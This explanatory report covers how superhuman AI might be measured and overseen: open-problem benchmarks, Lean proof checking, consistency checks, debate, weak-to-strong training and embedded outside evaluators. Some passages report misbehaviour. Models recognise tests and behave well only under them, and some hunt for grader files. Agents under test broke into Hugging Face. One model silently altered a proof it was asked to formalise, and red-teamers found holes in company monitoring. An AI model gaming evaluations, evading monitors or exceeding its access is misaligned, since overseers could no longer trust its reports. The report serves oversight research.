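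Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that further progress requires combining language models with symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and programs. Their experiments only weakly support this broad claim. They included models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, and provide little evidence about the systems of late 2026. In the forecasting comparison, the method used as the gold standard for prediction also determined which sequences counted as simple, which gave it an advantage.

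The idea could still be useful apart from those results. Anyone can verify an answer by running the program and comparing its output with the sequence. An evaluator can keep generating new sequences, so memorising old ones doesn't help. Because no procedure can compute K in general, a system that finds a shorter program than anyone expected gets a better score. Genewein and colleagues think frameworks of this kind could lead to tests that keep working at superhuman levels.

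A sequence can have low complexity and still be too difficult to use in a test. Encryption software, for example, uses a short program and a secret key to produce digits that look random, and no known method can recover the program in a reasonable time. Every system would score zero on a test full of such sequences, so the designer has to choose sequences whose rules are hard but possible to find. Skill with abstract sequences also may not carry over to other work, such as a long negotiation or a laboratory experiment, which has little in common with a string of digits. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not capture every aspect of human cognition.

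### Unsolved problems

Evaluators can also use problems that nobody has solved. The hundreds of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős have become an informal test for AI, but they range from easy puzzles that few people had tried to questions central to whole fields. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a selection of these problems intended to make comparisons fair. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős problems, chose 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and that he considered both difficult and significant. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

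The conjectures are written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a model has to submit a complete proof or disproof in the same language. A separate program checks that the submission addresses the original statement and that every step follows. Nobody has to understand the proof for the result to count. People still have to check that each Lean statement expresses the intended problem. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Google DeepMind had already published 50 of the statements, and Bloom reviewed the rest, which Epoch AI had produced with AI.

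Each model gets one attempt per conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can write and run code and delegate work to copies of itself. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. A model's score is the share of the 68 conjectures it settles.

Epoch AI tested five models before launching the benchmark on 1 September. GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, at a cost of $218 and $247, and the other four models settled none. Its score of 3% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Repeated attempts were more convincing than the score, because GPT-6 Astra settled one of the two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four.

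With larger budgets and different set-ups, GPT-6 Astra solved three more problems. These do not count towards its score, but they show how much the results depend on the budget. It disproved one conjecture in two of four attempts, which cost $405 and $1,384, so a $300 limit would have hidden this ability. Reaching all five solutions took over $220,000 of computing, compared with about $20,000 for the official run, and 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems produced no solutions.

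This is what Genewein and colleagues mean when they say that feedback from open-ended problems is sparse. An attempt that comes close to a proof scores no higher than one that makes no progress. The official run cost about $10,000 per solution and did not show which of the other four models was best. Claude Fable 5.1 scored zero, although it matches GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's general index. A developer who wants to know whether a training change made a model slightly better would wait up to three days and probably see the same zeros as before.

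The Lean requirement means a model could make a mathematical breakthrough and still score zero, because a proof can take much more work to write in Lean than in ordinary mathematical prose. When an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture, the ordinary proof ran to 18 pages. A later translation into Lean took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a full proof of a deep result that the original could cite.

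By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, counting efforts outside Epoch AI. OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month accounted for many of them. Since those proofs may enter the training data of later models, Epoch AI plans to compare such models only on problems that were still open when their training data ended. Excluding all 17 would leave 51 conjectures, which are probably the harder ones.

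The set thus has a ceiling, but mathematicians can add to it. Bloom's catalogue listed 652 unsolved problems at the launch. Mathematicians would have to choose additions carefully, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a sister collection of open problems whose significance an editorial board judges. Judging significance would become harder if AI began to pose problems whose importance no mathematician could assess.

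A solved problem also does not show what kind of thinking produced the solution. According to the paper behind Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a solution may apply or recombine known techniques, which can be legitimate research, and its originality can be hard to judge. A high score would therefore not settle whether AI can form new concepts.

### Economic output

Genewein and colleagues also mention indirect measures, such as gains in economic productivity and more efficient use of resources. These measures turn sales, working hours, wages or costs into a sum of money or a rate of growth, neither of which has an upper limit. Nobody has to write a test or decide in advance which abilities matter, because customers pay for what they find useful.

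Cost already distinguishes models that get the same score on ordinary tests. GPT-6 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.1 on Artificial Analysis's general index at about 40% of the cost per task. Developers can keep comparing costs after every model gets full marks on a test, but a model that does old work more cheaply can't necessarily do anything new.

Total sales are harder to interpret because prices fall so fast. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has dropped by a factor of 5 to 13 a year since 2023. If the price of a task falls by 90% and customers buy five times as many tasks, revenue halves even though AI does five times the work. Revenue can also rise when the models haven't improved, because more companies have learned to use them.

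Counting the work itself has a different weakness. If AI doubled the amount of code a company's programmers wrote but the company released hardly any more finished software, the extra code might be worth little, or testing, approval and marketing might have become the bottleneck. In either case, counting lines of code would greatly overestimate the effect on the economy, though counting releases might miss a real change in what the systems could do. A line count would also overstate the contribution of the Lean translation of the 18-page Erdős proof, because the translation is so much longer than the original.

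The broadest indicator is economic growth. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI's effect might show up as a century of ordinary growth within ten years. If ordinary growth is 2% a year, the economy becomes about 7.2 times larger in a century. Doing that in a decade would take annual growth of almost 22%. Growth that fast would be hard to miss, but it would come only after the AI systems responsible had spread through the economy.

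### What would serve a regulator

Genewein and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to design a finite, practical benchmark that measures general superhuman intelligence instead of performance on isolated tasks. They add that people given an ASI would not recognise it if they gave it only mundane work. Partial measures may be enough for developers, who mainly look for improvement, but a regulator needs more, and in a form that developers cannot easily distort.

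Unsolved problems are more useful as tests for a regulator than for a developer. A verified solution proves that the AI has the ability, and anyone can rerun the checker without trusting the company. The same approach could work for dangerous abilities. For example, Genewein and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that AI autonomously found and validated nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Such flaws would let an intruder gain greater control of a machine. A working attack on a flaw that no expert had found is strong evidence of superhuman skill in that area, and the regulator needs no human score to recognise it. But a failure may only reflect a small budget.

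The ECI could serve as an early warning, because outsiders can calculate it from published results. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress and found that their method usually detected it within two to three months. But in simulations without any acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. If progress accelerated in 10 out of 100 periods and the method caught every case, there would be 10 true alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be genuine. That is good enough to justify a closer look, as Ho and colleagues recommend, but not to trigger a burdensome restriction automatically.

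Writing an ECI value into law would also be awkward. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds data, so an old model's score can shift even though the model has not changed. A government could avoid this by freezing one version, but its benchmarks would then saturate.

Contests would be most useful to a regulator when the opponent represents something the regulator wants to protect. If a new model kept breaking through the defences that hospitals actually use, the regulator would learn of a risk to hospitals that it could not infer from the model's chess rating. The trial would have to use current defences and run on an isolated copy of the network.

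For now, setter-solver and compression tests are mainly tools for developers. To use a setter-solver test, a regulator would need a setter nearly as capable as the systems it examined, and would probably have to get one from the industry it regulates. Compression tests are cheaper and harder to manipulate, since an official could generate new sequences in secret on the day of the test. But they would be of little use until researchers showed that the scores predict abilities the regulator cares about.

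Economic figures are easier to obtain because governments already collect data on tax, trade and employment. Those figures could help in planning for labour market changes. But a company might keep its most capable system for its own research, and that system could improve for months before visibly affecting sales or jobs.

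## Checking work that experts cannot judge unaided

### Finding an answer and checking it

Even with a perfect measure of a system's ability, nobody would know whether a particular piece of its work is right. An engineer might ask an AI for a proof that an encryption method is secure, a design for a reactor valve, or an argument that the next AI model is safe to release. If the system is right 99% of the time, someone still has to find out whether this answer is one of the 1% that are wrong.

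Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A school timetable may take days to draw up, but a program can check it for clashes in a moment. People could supervise far more capable systems if all work were like this. But suppose an AI draws up a timetable and claims that none could use fewer rooms. Checking that timetable doesn't settle the claim, which is about every timetable the school could have used. Safety claims tend to have the same form. One example is enough to show that a program has a dangerous flaw, but showing that it has none means ruling out a failure on every possible input.

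Experiments can answer some of these questions. Engineers can put a few valves under pressure until they break. No similar test can establish that a proof is correct or that an AI system will never misuse its access, so a judge has to rely on the argument itself. After trying ten research-level mathematics problems, OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness "is hard to establish without expert review".

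### How a proof checker works

A computer can check a mathematical proof completely if somebody writes it in a formal language. Lean, the programming language in which Epoch AI states its Erdős problems, is also a proof assistant. Users write the theorem in Lean and supply the proof as a program. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, then checks every step against a fixed set of logical rules. A calculator can confirm that 2 + 2 = 4, as Asterisk explains, but it cannot verify a proof that the square root of two is irrational, because that requires a chain of reasoning.

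The kernel checks every proof the same way, regardless of who wrote it or how they found it, so many people or AI systems can work on a problem together without trusting one another. Hartnett's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* describes how they can solve it in small pieces and reassemble them, confident that each piece is correct.

A Lean user can leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", or can add assumptions as axioms. Before relying on a result, a reviewer therefore has to check it for gaps and unexpected axioms, which Lean can list automatically. Cautious users also check the proof with a second, independently written kernel in case the first has a bug.

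Most of the effort goes into translating ordinary mathematics into Lean, and AI has made this much quicker. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. Its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

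### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

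Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that Lean formalisations cover about 42% of the AI's main results. If each of the 372 families has one main result, Lean has certified about 156, leaving about 216 for people to check. At one week each, one specialist would need more than four years. Many specialists could share the work, but only a few people can referee any given result. Producing those 216 results took the equivalent of about 27 days of ChatGPT Pro computing, not counting the problems the model failed to solve.

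OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after the release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the sign error, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The 17 affected manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but this is not an error rate, since nobody could have read the whole collection closely in a day.

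Independent experts have reviewed only a small part of the collection. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes.

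Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. This would help referees judge the uncertified proofs, because they need to know what the model does when it can't solve a problem. A model that usually reports that it failed deserves more trust than one that usually writes a plausible but false proof, and the published successes don't show which kind this model is.

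People may be unable to use the ideas in a proof even when it is correct. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had simplified his own work, but that he did not know whether anyone understood it (72news.ru, *FT*, 2026, relaying a Financial Times report). Nobody had reviewed the proof yet. A certificate may be enough for a bank that wants to know whether its encryption is secure, but an engineer who has to adapt a design to new conditions needs to know why it works.

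### Whether the formal statement is the one intended

Lean checks that a conclusion follows from the axioms, but not whether it is the conclusion people cared about. For example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one in Lean gives zero, because there are no natural numbers below zero. Suppose a company wants a guarantee that a purchasing program never exceeds its budget, and someone writes this as "budget minus spending is at least zero", with both amounts as natural numbers. Lean will accept a proof, but the statement would be true however much the program spent.

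Translation can also separate a formal proof from the written one that it supposedly confirms. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. They asked GPT-6 Astra to put into Lean a faulty proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The faulty proof factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which cannot be right, since at x = 0 this gives −1 while p(0) is 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). GPT-6 Astra silently used the correct one and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem was true and Lean accepted it, but the argument that the user had submitted was still wrong.

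Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. The paper claims to control one quantity using four additional derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the Lean code reaches a different bound by a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say that the Lean code is no evidence that the paper's written argument is right, though they do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen believes that the code contains a real solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have produced two separate proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

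They also offer a proof that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, a task they show to be harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a question that no program can always answer. This result concerns all possible texts, so two mathematicians can still agree on what one short theorem means. A careful release can make it manageable to check a translation into Lean. When OpenAI published ten earlier results in August 2026, it listed the exact Lean version of each of the twelve main theorems. A reader checking the translation had twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out. The reader also had to check any new definitions that those statements used.

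Formal proof could be valuable for AI safety where engineers can state exactly what they want. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI agents could use verified programs to repair their own critical components with less risk of breaking something. A specification might require that one program never reads another's memory. Nobody has a comparably exact definition of "does not manipulate its users", and a proof based on an inadequate definition could give false confidence.

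If a proof has not been formalised, even mathematicians have to check it by reading it. OpenAI announced in October that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. It has not released the 1,147-page proof, and a committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before publishing it.

### Consistency checks

A judge who doesn't know the right answer can still notice when several answers contradict one another. Suppose a forecasting system gives a probability of 0.7 that a law will pass by June and, when asked separately, 0.5 that it will not. These should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2. At least one of them must be wrong by 0.1 or more, and a judge can know this without any opinion on whether the law will pass.

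The mistake would cost money if the system bet on its forecasts. It would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the law passes, and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sold it both tickets would collect $1.20 and pay out $1 whether or not the law passed.

Lowering both forecasts by 0.1, to 0.6 and 0.4, would make them consistent and also more accurate. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which squares the error of each forecast, so lower is better. If the law passes, the original pair scores

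0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34

and the corrected pair scores 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. If the law fails, the scores are 0.74 and 0.72. The correction therefore helps in either case, though only slightly. It does not reveal the true probability, and a forecaster who answered 0.5 to every question would pass this check every time.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied consistency checks to chess, forecasting and legal decisions. A chess engine gave opposite evaluations of boards that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would move back and forth over time, although a record can only improve. An AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's criminal record. The chess result matters most for superhuman systems, because a human player would struggle to dispute the engine's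 evaluation of either board but can easily see that the two evaluations should match.

These results are over three years old and do not show how often newer models contradict themselves. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Daniel Paleka and colleagues used the betting argument to measure inconsistency by how much a trader could earn from a forecaster's contradictions. They found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. This makes consistency a useful early signal about forecasts that will take years to resolve, but the correlation comes from questions that people could eventually settle. A system's beliefs could also be consistent but false, and comparing its answers with each other would not reveal the error.

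### Debate

Safety arguments usually cannot be checked in Lean, because they rely on too many judgements, or with a consistency check, because they contain too few numbers. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to use AI to help a weaker judge assess a stronger system's work, an approach called scalable oversight. Genewein and colleagues expect this help to speed up human feedback, but they consider how to keep it both general and safe an open problem.

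Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides which has won. The judge does not need to follow the whole argument, because the debaters can narrow their disagreement. A critic of the 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof could say which half contained the error, then which half of that half, and so on, reaching a single page in eleven rounds. The judge would have to read only that page, provided the critic could find the error and the page made sense on its own.

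In theory, debate greatly expands what a judge with limited time can settle. A judge who hears from one AI can reliably settle problems in the class NP, where a correct answer has a short proof that is easy to check. If two AIs debate and both play perfectly, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is believed to be a much larger class. It contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time.

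Real debaters are imperfect, so a long argument may contain an error that neither side can locate. Under the earlier rules, an honest debater might also have needed far more computing power than its opponent to win. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it considers too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge directly. So the estimator doesn't have to find the exact error, as long as its probabilities are sensible.

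Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent, but only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold is a bad case. If each step independently has a 99.5% chance of being right, the whole chain has a chance of

0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

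At 99.99% per step, the figure is about 90%. Nobody can reliably tell 99.5% from 99.99% for a single step, so the judge would not know which conclusion to draw. The method is much better suited to arguments with several independent lines of support. The theorem also assumes that people judge the smallest claims correctly and that training produces debaters who play the game well. If people consistently misjudge some type of small claim, their mistake will carry through to the debate's conclusion.

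Experiments have given debate some support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. However, the debaters' advantage was that they had read the text and could quote it as evidence, while an ASI's advantage would lie in its reasoning, which is harder to quote. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues also found that debate helped weak AI judges when only the debaters had the text. On other tasks, they found mixed results when they compared debate with a judge answering alone.

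*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, estimates how quickly oversight weakens as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. The paper models oversight as a game between the two and gives each AI system an Elo rating for playing it, separate from its rating for general ability. The game rating stays flat while a system is too weak to play properly, rises linearly with general ability, and levels off once more ability no longer helps. The difference between the two players' game ratings determines the overseer's chance of success.

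They also consider a chain in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees the next. They estimate that oversight through debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the overseer is 400 Elo points weaker in general ability. The Elo formula would give the weaker side only about a 9% chance of winning a direct contest at that gap, so the debate format helps the overseer a great deal. But oversight that fails nearly half the time cannot be the only safeguard. The estimate also extrapolates from games between models that are now more than a year old.

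### Training a strong model with a weak supervisor

Developers might instead use a weak judge's imperfect feedback for training and rely on the stronger model to learn what the judge was trying to teach. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a small model in the role of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then calculated the performance gap recovered:

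PGR = (P_trained − P_weak) / (P_ceiling − P_weak)

P_weak is the small model's accuracy, P_trained is the large model's accuracy after learning from the small model's labels, and P_ceiling is the large model's accuracy after learning from correct labels. If these are 60%, 81% and 90%, the large model has recovered 21 of a possible 30 points, or 70%. A value of zero would mean that the large model was only as accurate as the small one.

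When a model at about the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, GPT-4 recovered close to 80% of the gap if the training method encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to how developers train assistants.

Burns and colleagues could run the experiment because they already had the correct labels. With a superhuman system, nobody would know P_ceiling, so nobody could calculate how much of the gap remained. The strong model may also have recovered so much of the gap because it had already learned the tasks from human text. Abilities that no human has described might not emerge so easily.

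Later work combined the two approaches. Hao Lang and colleagues, in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), gave weak supervisors the arguments from a debate between strong models, which improved training. Shashwat Goel and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), found that a strong model gained more from a weak supervisor when the two made different mistakes, which suggests that a weaker supervisor can still help if it has information the strong model lacks.

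### When the judges make the same mistakes

That finding leads to the main objection to using AI to judge AI. Companies train their models on similar text with similar methods, so a judge may overlook an error for the same reason that the model it is judging made it. If so, adding more judges would give a false sense of security.

Suppose three judges each make a mistake in 10% of cases, and the majority decides. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in

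3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of cases. Now suppose that 5% of cases mislead all three judges, while their remaining mistakes are independent and each judge is still wrong 10% of the time overall. The majority is then wrong in about 5.8% of cases, more than twice as many. A panel of 1,000 such judges would still be wrong in at least 5%.

Different AI models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that errors were becoming more alike as models improved. If this trend continues, AI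 judges will become less independent of the models they evaluate as people's need for them grows.

Defenders of debate can reply that a critic need not be independent, as long as it is motivated to look for faults. A writer who misses an error while drafting may find it when asked to criticise the same page. Khan and colleagues used copies of one model on both sides and still improved the judges' accuracy. GPT-6 Astra also provides some evidence. When Bastounis and colleagues asked it to look for discrepancies between one part of the Navier–Stokes paper and OpenAI's Lean code, it found the missing derivative in under four minutes. But they had already told it which result they doubted, and anyone who compared the two texts could see the mismatch. If two copies of a model share a false belief, they have no such text to compare, and neither has a reason to question the belief.

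Adding a different kind of check to a panel of AI judges can remove errors that another AI judge would not. The Lean proof checker's kernel and a pressure test on a valve are not trained on internet data, so their failures should have little to do with those of a language model. Errors can still enter when an AI translates a safety requirement into a formal statement. It may misunderstand the requirement and write the wrong statement, and a related model may approve it. A person is most useful as a judge at this step, where the text is short and the question is what people want.

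An evaluator can also measure some of the overlap by giving the judges work containing known errors and counting how often they all miss the same one. The resulting figure is realistic for errors that people can recognise, but may not be for subtler ones. For a harder test, AI judges could record their verdicts now on the proofs in the uncertified mathematics manuscripts. Each later formalisation or confirmed error would show which judges had been right and whether the others had failed together.

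## Outside evaluators and the access they need

### Testing a finished model

The company that builds an AI system holds nearly all the evidence needed to check it. For years, companies shared this evidence mainly at the end of development, when outside evaluators received the trained model, ran some tests, and reported around the time of release. Some evaluators had more than 20 working days before release, some had less than a week, and others had no early access.

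OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the outside testing of GPT-5. Outside groups tested whether the model could work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers, plan laboratory experiments or attack computer networks. Some received versions with fewer safeguards, which show what a user who bypassed the safeguards might get. Others could read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI offered to pay all the evaluators, whatever they found, and some declined.

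The evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI had to approve their publications in writing. Its contracts also treated anything they discovered with an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. An evaluator who convinced OpenAI that a model was too dangerous to release would therefore have needed permission to tell the public why. Little had changed by June 2026. METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol (the model's saved state at the end of training), and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's account.

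In September 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, gave three reasons why such tests are no longer enough. Companies use their models internally before release, so harm can occur before a final test. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, so the harm came from the company's own use of AI rather than a customer's. Such risks will grow if companies keep their most capable systems for their own research.

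One remedy is to test earlier and more often. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes a schedule with a test whenever a model in training overtakes the best existing one, and after any major change, such as giving a released model a new tool. METR went further in a pilot that examined the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

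Tests of a model also reveal little about the company's procedures, such as how its software monitors agents and how its staff respond to alarms. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring system in early 2026 and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI that also found new vulnerabilities. An evaluator who could only send questions to the model would have missed the vulnerabilities at both companies.

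### Models that recognise tests

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 wrote in its reasoning that it was probably facing a test, and then decided not to misbehave. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that this kind of awareness rose from 1–2% in that model to 20.6% in experimental models. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" to find out how the test would score them.

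Hobbhahn, who works at Apollo, also describes experiments in which researchers changed a model's awareness of being tested. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when they removed this awareness and less common when they added it. This suggests that models behaved well partly because they knew about the test, and it is better evidence than a correlation.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share m of ordinary situations, recognises a share a of all tests, and always behaves well when it recognises one. The evaluator then observes misbehaviour at a rate of

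m × (1 − a)

If m is 5% and a is 20.6%, the observed rate is about 4%, which is close to the true rate. If a rises to 99%, the observed rate falls to 0.05%, and the evaluator needs about 2,000 tests on average to see one case, instead of the 20 needed if a were zero. Evaluators could correct for this if they knew the value of a, but they estimate it largely from what models write in their reasoning, so a model that stopped mentioning its suspicions would appear to have none.

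More realistic tests would help for a while, but models get better at telling tests from real use as their general ability improves. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that frontier models can already do this with high reliability, and recommends that policymakers keep model reasoning readable by people, standardise access for outside evaluators and strengthen the safeguards that apply after release.

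Apollo Research (2026) also wants deeper access, including to a model's internal workings. Records of a model's everyday work inside the company are useful because nobody staged that work as a test. Training records can show whether the company unintentionally rewarded deception, which may be easier to find there than in the behaviour of a finished model that has learned to hide it.

Apollo Research admits that developers will always know more about their own training runs than outsiders can. But recognising a model that secretly pursues its own aims takes skills that product development does not teach, and an outside group can learn them once and use them at several companies. This only works if most companies give such groups access. An outside group can also read trade secrets and publish only its conclusion, which protects the secrets but requires the public to trust the group.

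### The agreements of October and November 2026

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised this in an essay in September, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that OpenAI would do the same. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four groups that would assess it from inside the company as embedded evaluators: Apollo, METR, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that develops ways to analyse what happens inside a model.

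The table shows what each group is to find out and what it can use. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful actions.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Company laptops, office space, and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, records of flagged behaviour, and researchers |
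| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed in its largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, records of training and tests, and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards | A handful of models, their full chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts, and safety documents |
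| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitor training runs, find faults and improve alignment | Internal models and systems, analysed with Goodfire's own software |

METR's task at Anthropic is the broadest. A narrow task is more likely to produce an answer, and Apollo's four claims about OpenAI's models are specific enough to be proved wrong. Two of them are that models have not tried to subvert safeguards during internal use and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. But narrow tasks are poorly suited to finding problems the company did not think of when it drew up the agreement.

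Altman had promised "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states plainly that its own access is not comparable. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what it got. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to a footnote in which OpenAI describes the scope of METR's work as less expansive than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

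OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners and the fact that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. The published terms make that conclusion hard to dispute. It is not yet clear whether the pilots will lead to something broader, though Transluce expects its own to do so in early 2027.

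The work at OpenAI is also short. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and Apollo has four months. Apollo's team has six people, as does METR's at Anthropic. Transluce and Apollo both have far longer than the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, who had two days on site at first and six days in total.

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace costs. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations either, but it does use the companies' models for free. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could turn down an assessment on unacceptable terms without running out of money. Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work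 may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Mowshowitz compares it to contract work, and the public should not count it as an independent check.

### What evaluators can publish

METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic without the company's approval, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may say it disagrees with a removal, as long as it does not reveal the removed content.

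Not all of Anthropic's evaluators have these rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish freely. Groups in the bottom tier, such as SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo has a similar arrangement, under which OpenAI may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors can explain how removals affected their conclusions. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, before signing these agreements, OpenAI had also asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish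 them. Such a delay is reasonable for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but harder to justify for a finding about the company's own conduct.

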